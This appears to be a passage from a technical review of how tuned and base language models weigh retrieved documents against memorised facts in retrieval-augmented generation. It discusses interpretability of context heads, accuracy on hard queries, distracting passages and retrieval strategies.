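Replacing the outputs of five context heads with their averages reduced the share of contextual answers by 31 to 83 percentage points in the base models and by 10 to 34 points in the tuned ones. The effect was smaller in the tuned models partly because they gave fewer contextual answers to begin with. Doing the same to random upper-layer heads changed the share by no more than 3 points on average.

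It is less clear how the same heads produce different behaviour after tuning. Pandere and colleagues gave each head an index that compares its push toward the contextual answer with its push toward the memorised one:

$$S = \frac{\text{context pull} - \text{memory pull}}{|\text{context pull}| + |\text{memory pull}|} .$$

The index is 1 for a pure context head and −1 for a pure memory head. Tuning changed it by less than 0.05 on average in every model, although behaviour changed a great deal. Because the index is a ratio, it would not change for a head that only became stronger or weaker overall. Like activation patching, the ranking could miss components that recall the true answer whatever the document states.

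### Does tuning favour memory?

In Pandere and colleagues' experiments, tuning made all three models follow a single false sentence much less often, but it made little difference when a coherent passage supported the same falsehood.

| Followed the false statement, % | Sentence, base | Sentence, tuned | Passage, base | Passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
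| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Retrieved documents usually look more like the passages than the sentences, so for RAG these results suggest only a small shift toward memory, at least in models of this size. Tuned models were also more likely to give neither the contextual nor the memorised answer. In Gemma, these replies rose from 0 to 48 out of 870, so contextual answers fell slightly more than memorised answers rose.

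Fouilhé and colleagues, who used one-sentence conflicts, compared base and post-trained models of the same size in two families. Ministral-3 has two post-trained versions, one for following instructions and one for reasoning at length before answering. Post-training did not consistently raise or lower the share of memorised answers. The table shows the changes in percentage points.

| Change in memorised answers | Qwen3 | Ministral-3 Instruct | Ministral-3 Reasoning |
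|---|---|---|---|
| World capitals | −10.0 | +41.4 | −13.8 |
| Athletes' sports | −11.8 | +7.1 | −3.0 |
| Book authors | −11.4 | +38.0 | +4.5 |
| Company headquarters | +0.1 | +12.1 | −2.4 |
| Company founders | −11.1 | +17.1 | +2.8 |
| Official languages | −31.8 | +10.0 | −18.1 |
| All | −12.7 | +20.9 | −5.0 |

Even within a model family, the averages hide opposite effects of post-training. For book authors, post-training reduced memorised answers by 59.8 points in the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 and raised them by 7.2 points in the 14-billion-parameter one. If tuning can shift the balance between memorised and retrieved answers this far in either direction, results from one tuned model are a poor guide to its base version or to another tuned model.

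The wording of the prompts may explain some of the disagreement between the two studies. Pandere and colleagues' one-sentence prompts repeat the opening of the false statement word for word ("The official language of Afghanistan is French. The official language of Afghanistan is"), which makes copying an obvious way to continue. Fouilhé and colleagues put a question between the false statement and the model's answer. A base model may be especially likely to continue a repeated pattern, and tuning may weaken that tendency without making memory stronger.

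### What identical prompts leave out

Both studies gave base and tuned models the same raw text, without the chat markers that a tuned model normally receives. Fouilhé and colleagues did this because their results depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. If only the tuned models had received chat markers, any difference from the base models could have come from either the markers or the training.

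Testing without chat templates takes tuned models outside the format they were trained for. *A Tale of Trust and Accuracy* (2024) compared base and tuned models on questions with retrieved documents. Without the templates, the base models were more accurate in all but one comparison. On TriviaQA, the base version of Llama 2 scored 17.88 points higher than the tuned version, and the base version of Llama 3 scored 37.5 points higher. The study attributes part of the Llama 3 gap to the tuned model's reliance on its template.

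*On the Loss of Context Awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* found that tuned models became worse at extracting information from user-supplied text when the chat template was present. The study links this to a bias that models learn about the different roles in a conversation. Comparing models on raw prompts, without the template, would not detect such a bias, even if it affected every ordinary use of the model.

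Fouilhé and colleagues also limited each reply to ten tokens, too few for a reasoning model to work through the conflict. As a check, they directly compared the probabilities of the two complete answers. The share of memorised answers correlated at about 0.98 between the two methods, so cutting replies short probably doesn't explain the differences. The check doesn't show what a reasoning model would answer after reasoning.

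A fuller comparison would test the base and tuned versions of a model, each with and without the template. This matters even more for hidden-state studies, because the template changes which token comes last in the prompt, so a difference between base and tuned states at that position could come partly from the token itself.

### Reliance on documents during tuning

Comparing a base model with its tuned version also does not show what happens during tuning. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tracked Llama2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B throughout instruction tuning on three common datasets. They tested each model on altered biographies, on passages about invented world events, and on instructions that conflict with a famous quotation. One such instruction is to write a phrase that begins "Absence makes the heart grow" and ends in "heavy".

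During tuning, the models' use of the supplied text first increased and then declined. For Llama2-7B on the TULU dataset, the share of answers that followed the text rose from about 30% to 60%, then fell to around 35%. Meanwhile, the model kept improving on standard benchmarks. Some of the early rise may come from learning the prompt format, since the tests used the tuning dataset's template.

This curve might explain the inconsistent effects in Fouilhé and colleagues' table. The same kind of training could leave a model relying on documents more than its base version, less, or about equally, depending on when the developers stop it.

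Goyal and colleagues looked for the cause of the decline by changing the training data. Removing examples that named countries or their capitals did not stop the decline on questions about capitals, so newly memorised facts did not explain it. Keeping only examples with an accompanying text, about 30% of the Alpaca dataset, did not stop it either. The decline almost disappeared when they also removed examples whose answers the model could already predict well without the text.

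Their example is a text saying that someone loved playing the violin. The model needs the text to answer a question about which instrument an unknown person called Emmy played, but it can answer the same question about Einstein from memory. Both cases seem to train the model to use a document, but the second also rewards it for ignoring the text.

A simplified network with one layer and one attention head shows how this could produce a rise and then a fall. Its input is a context word $c$, a subject $s$ and a relation $r$, such as "Bangkok, Thailand, capital". The scores for the next word are

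$$z = \alpha_c v_c + \alpha_s v_s + \alpha_r v_r ,$$

where each $\alpha$ is the attention that the last token gives to a word, and each $v$ is the set of scores which that word contributes. At first, examples that need the context have the largest errors, so training moves attention from the subject to the context. Once those errors shrink, the examples that the model can answer from memory have more influence, and training moves attention back to the subject. Goyal and colleagues prove that this reversal can happen within two training steps, provided that $v$ stays fixed and at least half of the examples need the context.

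In Llama2-7B, average attention to the context also rose and fell during tuning on Alpaca. The researchers don't treat this as proof of the mechanism. They averaged over all layers, so the result doesn't show whether the change happened early or late in the network.

*On the Loss of Context-awareness in General Instruction Fine-tuning* (2024), an earlier version of the work on chat templates, identifies a related problem in three instruction-tuning datasets, which contain few examples that depend on the user's text. As a remedy, the paper proposes marking such examples with a special token during training. Including that token in later prompts made models use the supplied text more.

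Goyal and colleagues added examples in which the text contradicts a known fact. When these amounted to 10% of the size of Alpaca, the model followed altered biographies more often but did no better on the quotation task. Its accuracy on SQuAD, where the text normally agrees with the facts, fell from 76% to 62%.

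## What the pattern means for questions the model cannot answer alone

Yeh and Li expect the return toward memory in the late layers to do the most harm on hard queries, where only the document can supply a correct answer. Models do use relevant documents less well on hard queries than on easy ones, but it is much less clear that the late layers are the reason.

### Accuracy on easy and hard queries

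The table gives the percentage of correct answers with one relevant document in the prompt, first for easy queries and then for hard ones.

| Easy / hard, % correct | Gemma3-27B | Llama4-17B | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 90.4 / 65.2 | 89.8 / 62.8 | 93.8 / 64.5 |
| NQ | 79.8 / 62.1 | 85.9 / 64.0 | 88.9 / 66.7 |
| PopQA | 91.0 / 70.5 | 92.1 / 79.8 | 94.6 / 81.0 |
| StrategyQA | 72.7 / 44.3 | 76.3 / 35.3 | 84.9 / 44.0 |

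Easy queries are defined as those the model answers correctly without documents, and hard queries as those it gets wrong. With one relevant document, accuracy on hard queries rises from 0% to between 35.3% and 81.0%, and it exceeds 60% on every dataset except StrategyQA. So whatever the late layers do, the document usually keeps enough influence to supply an answer the model didn't have.

A gap of 12 to 41 points remains between easy and hard queries. For all three models, it is widest on StrategyQA, where the model must combine several facts. For Llama and Qwen, it is narrowest on PopQA, where each question is about a single fact on a little-known subject. The size of the gap therefore seems to depend at least partly on how much reasoning a question takes.

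The samples are small, with between 41 and 134 hard queries per model and dataset. The 95% margin of error for an accuracy $p$ measured on $n$ questions is roughly

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which comes to 13 points for Gemma on TriviaQA (50 hard queries), 15 for Qwen on TriviaQA (41) and 8 for Gemma on PopQA (134). Differences between models on one dataset therefore mean little, but the easy-hard gap has the same direction in all twelve cases and is unlikely to be chance.

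These margins are approximate. Gemma's 65.2% can't be a share of 50 questions, because that would be 32.6 questions, so Yeh and Li probably scored each question-document pair separately. Pairs that share a question are not independent tests, and questions with many relevant documents count for more.

### Other explanations for the gap

Yeh and Li count a document as relevant even if it supplies only one of the facts a question needs. The model can fill in the missing facts from memory when the query is easy, but often can't when it is hard.

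Suppose that a share $s$ of relevant documents is sufficient to answer the question, and that the model reads those correctly at a rate $r$, whether the query is easy or hard. When the document is insufficient, the model falls back on memory, which gives the right answer at a rate $m$ on easy queries and never on hard ones. Then

$$\text{accuracy}_{\text{easy}} = sr + (1-s)m, \qquad \text{accuracy}_{\text{hard}} = sr .$$

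With $s = 0.7$, $r = 0.93$ and $m = 0.85$, accuracy is 90.6% on easy queries and 65.1% on hard ones, almost the same as Gemma's results on TriviaQA. I chose these values to match those results, so they are not evidence that 30% of the documents were insufficient. They show that the gap could arise without late layers weakening the document's influence.

Yeh and Li could test this with labels they already have. When GPT-5 classified the documents, it also recorded whether each one supported the answer directly, indirectly or as one step of several. The published tables don't separate accuracy by these labels.

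*Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses a stricter standard than relevance. A context is sufficient only if it contains all the information needed for a definitive answer. "Ali lives in Paris" doesn't establish which country Ali lives in, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient. Gemini 1.5 Pro judged sufficiency with 93% accuracy on 115 examples labelled by people.

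The strongest models Joren and colleagues tested usually answered correctly when the context was sufficient, but they still made errors, and generally gave a wrong answer more often than they abstained. Incomplete documents therefore can't explain every failure. The researchers traced some of these errors to reference answers that contradicted the source, and others to models that failed to combine facts or do the arithmetic. In many cases, the researchers couldn't identify the cause.

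A model may also answer wrongly because the passage is difficult to read. In *Retrieval Helps or Hurts?*, Maekawa, Iso and colleagues (2024) gave models a supporting passage for each of 14,837 questions about common and rare facts. Even Flan-T5-small, which with only 60 million parameters can't have memorised many of these facts, answered 78.1% correctly. Its mistakes included choosing a name that appeared near the question's words in the passage. Asked for Charles Wesley's mother, it answered "Mary White", his grandmother, although the passage named Susanna Wesley as his mother. A model can evidently use a document without having memorised the facts in it, but it may still choose the wrong answer when the passage contains several candidates.

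The way Yeh and Li formed the groups also matters, because questions a strong model gets wrong are likely to be more obscure, ambiguous or badly labelled than average. If four of 200 questions had faulty reference answers, all four would probably end up among the hard queries. For Qwen on TriviaQA, they would make up about a tenth of that group. The effect on accuracy would be smaller if the documents repeated the faulty answer, because a model that followed them would be marked correct.

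An older model's results suggest that the choice of questions and documents matters a lot. In Kortukov and colleagues' experiments, Llama 2 7B used a document to correctly answer 79.3% of the TriviaQA questions and 79.6% of the NQ questions it had got wrong without one. Yeh and Li's much newer and larger models answered only 62% to 67% of their own hard queries from these datasets correctly. Kortukov and colleagues' documents always contained the answer, and Llama 2 7B fails without documents on many questions that are easy for newer models, so the newer models are unlikely to be worse at reading documents.

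### Whether the wrong answers come from memory

If late layers restore a memorised answer, the model's wrong answers to hard queries should often be the same ones it gives without a document. Yeh and Li collected both sets of answers but didn't report how often they matched.

Kortukov and colleagues did make this comparison, and on average Llama 2 7B kept its memorised answer in only 1.6% of cases. The larger Mixtral-8x7B kept its memorised answer in 2.2% of cases and gave a different wrong answer in about 21%. Memorised answers were most common for Mixtral on TriviaQA, at 6.2%, but even there they made up only about a quarter of the errors. If Yeh and Li's models behave similarly, they return to their original answer in only a minority of their failures on hard queries.

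Memory can also cause a new error. Kortukov and colleagues found that a model was more likely to keep its wrong answer if that answer also appeared somewhere in the document, an effect they call parametric bias. If a model's memorised answer is that Eric Clapton burned his guitar, a passage that mentions both Clapton and Hendrix might mislead it, but one that mentions only Hendrix is much less likely to. The finding shows that memory affects how a model reads a document, but not in which layers this happens.

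Even without the original answers, we can partly check whether a model repeated itself on StrategyQA, because each question has only two possible answers. A model that was wrong both with and without a document must have given the same answer twice. With a relevant document, Llama 4 answered 56.2% of hard StrategyQA queries incorrectly and 35.3% correctly, and declined the remaining 8.5%. Every incorrect answer repeats the one it gave without the document, except on queries where it first abstained, which Yeh and Li also counted as hard.

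This is weaker evidence for a return to memory than it looks, because guessing would also produce many wrong answers. A model that ignored its earlier answer and tossed a coin whenever it replied would be wrong on about 46% of the queries. Llama was wrong on more, 56.2%, but with only 60 hard queries the difference could be chance. Gemma was wrong on 35.4% and right on 44.3%, which is somewhat better than guessing.

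A repeated answer may also come from poor reasoning rather than memory. To decide whether Aristotle used a laptop, a model needs to know roughly when he lived and when laptops appeared, and then compare the dates. A model that compares them badly will probably do so again after reading a document about Aristotle's life. Stating every necessary fact in the prompt could separate the two explanations. If the model still gave the same wrong answer, the problem would more likely be its reasoning than a missing or rejected fact.

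Yeh and Li find that tuned models sometimes give more wrong answers to hard queries with a relevant document than with a distracting one. They suggest that weak memory may be competing with the document. A simpler explanation is that the models refuse to answer more often when the document is distracting. On hard TriviaQA queries, Gemma gave wrong answers to 27.8% with a relevant document and 25.1% with a distracting one, but it declined to answer 7.0% with a relevant document and 74.2% with a distracting one. Among the queries it tried to answer, it got 30% wrong with a relevant document and 97% wrong with a distracting one.

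### Known and unknown facts in CounterFact

The gap is even larger in Yuan and colleagues' CounterFact results. Before any intervention, Llama2-7B completed 90.90% of known facts correctly but 42.53% of unknown ones, even though each prompt had just stated the fact in other words. Llama3.1-8B and Llama3.2-3B had gaps of about 44 percentage points.

Yuan and colleagues call a fact known if the model answers correctly without the context, and unknown otherwise. For an unknown fact, the model may therefore have memorised something false or nothing at all. All the contexts were true, so these results don't show what happens when a document contradicts a correct memory.

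Early exit, which skips the late layers, raised Llama2-7B's accuracy on unknown facts from 42.53% to 66.47% but lowered its accuracy on known facts from 90.90% to 86.86%. The other two models showed the same pattern, though Llama3.2-3B lost less than a percentage point on known facts. We would expect this if late layers add memorised knowledge, which helps when it is correct and hurts when it isn't. These results are probably the most direct support for Yeh and Li's claim about hard queries.

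However, the two groups may also differ in how the model words its answers. The overall score of 54.32% implies that Llama2-7B knew only about a quarter of the facts. By contrast, *When Context Misleads* (2026) reports that its models answered between 73.0% and 92.8% of its CounterFact questions without context. The models and prompts differ, but such a large gap suggests that Yuan and colleagues' strict scoring put some facts that Llama2-7B had memorised into the unknown group.

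If Llama2-7B tends to complete a sentence with a phrase, exact-match scoring will reject its answer with or without the context. The fact then counts as unknown, and the model appears to ignore the context. Early exit may help in such cases just by producing shorter answers. Yuan and colleagues could check this by rescoring the same outputs with a method that accepts equivalent wording. If the gap remained about as large, the memory explanation would be much stronger.

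### Adding more documents

Yeh and Li's advice to retrieve broadly works less well for hard queries. When they put all 20 retrieved documents in the prompt, average accuracy on easy queries stayed about the same as with one relevant document alone. On hard queries, accuracy fell in ten of the twelve cases, and the average across all twelve dropped by 9 points.

The next table covers hard queries only. Each cell gives accuracy with one relevant document, with that document plus three distracting ones, and with all 20 retrieved documents.

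| Hard queries, % correct | TriviaQA | NQ | PopQA | StrategyQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma3-27B | 65.2 / 57.1 / 61.5 | 62.1 / 47.8 / 53.5 | 70.5 / 58.0 / 69.1 | 44.3 / 27.9 / 24.2 |
| Llama4-17B | 62.8 / 48.4 / 43.8 | 64.0 / 47.7 / 57.1 | 79.8 / 67.9 / 65.4 | 35.3 / 27.1 / 30.4 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 64.5 / 55.3 / 68.0 | 66.7 / 51.2 / 52.4 | 81.0 / 57.1 / 58.5 | 44.0 / 30.7 / 47.9 |

With 20 documents, Llama's accuracy on hard TriviaQA queries fell from 62.8% to 43.8%, and Qwen's on hard PopQA queries fell from 81.0% to 58.5%. The two lower figures are imprecise. They would fit 14 correct answers out of 32 and 24 out of 41, which would give each a margin of error of at least 15 points. Accuracy fell in ten of twelve cases, which is stronger evidence than any single drop.

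Three distracting documents reduced accuracy on hard queries in every case, by 13.7 points on average, compared with 5.5 on easy ones. Three random documents reduced accuracy on hard queries by only about 2.5 points. The harm therefore comes mainly from passages that resemble the question, and much less from the extra text in the prompt.

*When Context Misleads* suggests why misleading documents do more harm on hard queries. A method that uses memory to correct for a misleading document works only if the model has stored the right answer. Without a document, models answered only 39.4% to 61.2% of the questions in ConflictBank, one of the study's benchmarks, which limits what any such correction could achieve. A model that has stored the fact that Hendrix burned the guitar can disregard a passage that credits Clapton, but a model without that fact must rely on the passages alone. On this view,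 hard queries lack the protection that memory provides on easy ones, whether or not late layers favour memory.

Parametric bias may add to the problem, because with 20 documents in the prompt, one of them is more likely to contain the model's own wrong answer.

### How distracting passages mislead models

Amiraz, Cuconasu and colleagues (2025), in *The Distracting Effect*, measured how misleading a passage is instead of just labelling it as distracting. They told a model to reply "NO-RESPONSE" if the passage $p$ didn't answer the question $q$, gave it only irrelevant passages, and computed

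$$\mathrm{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{NO-RESPONSE} \mid q, p).$$

A score near 1 means the model will almost certainly try to answer from a passage that doesn't help. The scores correlated strongly across seven models from three families, so the same passages tended to mislead different models.

A further experiment used questions from Natural Questions (NQ) and combined a passage containing the answer with a distracting one. Distracting passages with scores below 0.2 lowered accuracy by 0.5 to 5.4 points, while those with scores above 0.8 lowered it by about 6 to 11. Llama-3.3-70B, a larger model, still lost 5.9 points.

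In one example, Falcon-3-3B was asked which film features the song "On the Road Again". The relevant passage pointed to *Honeysuckle Rose*. The distracting passage described as a misconception the belief that the song first appeared in *Smokey and the Bandit II*, but the model gave that film as its answer. It answered correctly when a less distracting passage was used instead, so the error depended on the text in the prompt and can be explained without assuming that the model had memorised the wrong film.

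Better search doesn't remove this problem. Amiraz and colleagues found that the irrelevant passages a search system ranked highest were also the most misleading. After reranking, in which a second model reorders the search results, the irrelevant passages near the top were even more misleading. Reranking can still be worthwhile, because it also moves relevant passages up. But the irrelevant passages that remain near the top are ones that both systems ranked highly, and they may well mislead the model that writes the answer.

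Training on highly distracting passages can help. After Amiraz and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B this way, its accuracy on NQ prompts without a relevant passage rose from 12.8% to 32.0%. Accuracy on prompts with a relevant passage rose from 56.7% to 59.8%, though training on ordinary search results raised it to 62.4%. When no passage is relevant, the correct answer has to come from memory, so the training probably taught the model to ignore bad documents and answer from memory instead. That is useful for easy queries, but when a query is hard and no document is relevant, the model should decline to answer or search again.

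### Deciding when to retrieve and when to answer

Retrieval is most useful for rare facts. Maekawa and colleagues estimated how common a fact is by counting how often Wikipedia mentions a subject along with the relevant kind of fact, such as a person and their education. Without documents, GPT-3.5's accuracy dropped sharply when this count was below 10. With retrieved passages, it dropped less. For common facts, retrieval often made answers worse. GPT-3.5 correctly answered without documents that George H. W. Bush had attended Yale, but changed its answer to Texas A&M when given a passage about his presidential library there.

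Maekawa and colleagues used these counts to decide when to retrieve, which improved accuracy by up to 10.1%. They measured this gain on models from 2023, and the threshold for newer models is presumably different. Memorising more facts has not removed the need for documents. *Learning Facts at Scale with Active Reading* (2025) covers ways to improve what models memorise, but still reports a substantial gap between answering from memory and answering with the correct document.

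For hard queries, it makes sense to search widely but pass only a few documents to the model. A wide search increases the chance of finding the answer, and filtering limits the number of misleading passages in the prompt. *Classifying and Addressing the Diversity of Errors in Retrieval-Augmented Generation Systems* (Leung, Belbahri and colleagues, 2025) recommends a cutoff that adapts to the search results instead of a fixed number of passages. It also suggests training the reranker on passages that look relevant but aren't, and splitting multi-part questions into separate ones.

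Leung and colleagues list sixteen kinds of error in these systems, and relying on memorised knowledge is only one of them. In one of their examples, the system split a document just after the sentence stating that a travel company had introduced an online booking platform. The model received only the second part, which called it a "user-friendly platform", and replied that the context didn't specify which platform it was. Changing the model's late layers could not have recovered the missing sentence.

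A system also needs to recognise when the documents don't contain the answer. The tuned models in Yeh and Li's study often declined to answer in that situation, but other models have done so much less reliably. In *Toward Robust RALMs*, Park and Lee (2024) gave models some NQ questions for which none of the top five documents contained the answer, and told them to reply "unanswerable" in such cases. Llama 2 7B gave a wrong answer to 95.8% of these questions, and GPT-4o mini to 53.9%. Gemma 7B declined more often, but it also declined 28.6% of the questions that its documents did answer.

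A model that refused whenever the context was insufficient would withhold many correct answers. Joren and colleagues found that models answered 35% to 62% of questions correctly with insufficient context. In most of these cases the model probably knew the answer. Sometimes, though, it guessed a yes-or-no question correctly, or it knew all but one of the facts it needed and found that one in the document.

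One system used a simple classifier to predict wrong answers from two signals: whether a judge model considered the context sufficient, and how confident the answering model was. The system withheld any answer whose predicted risk of being wrong was too high. Compared with using confidence alone, this raised the share of correct answers among those given by up to 2 to 10%, depending on the model and dataset. The sufficiency signal brought no improvement for Gemma 2 27B on Musique, a dataset of questions that take several steps.

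Before adopting one of the methods that weaken late layers, an engineer could check where a system's wrong answers to hard queries come from. If most of these answers match what the model says without documents, such a method may help. If most match names or dates in distracting passages, better filtering is more promising, and increasing the document's influence could make those errors more common.
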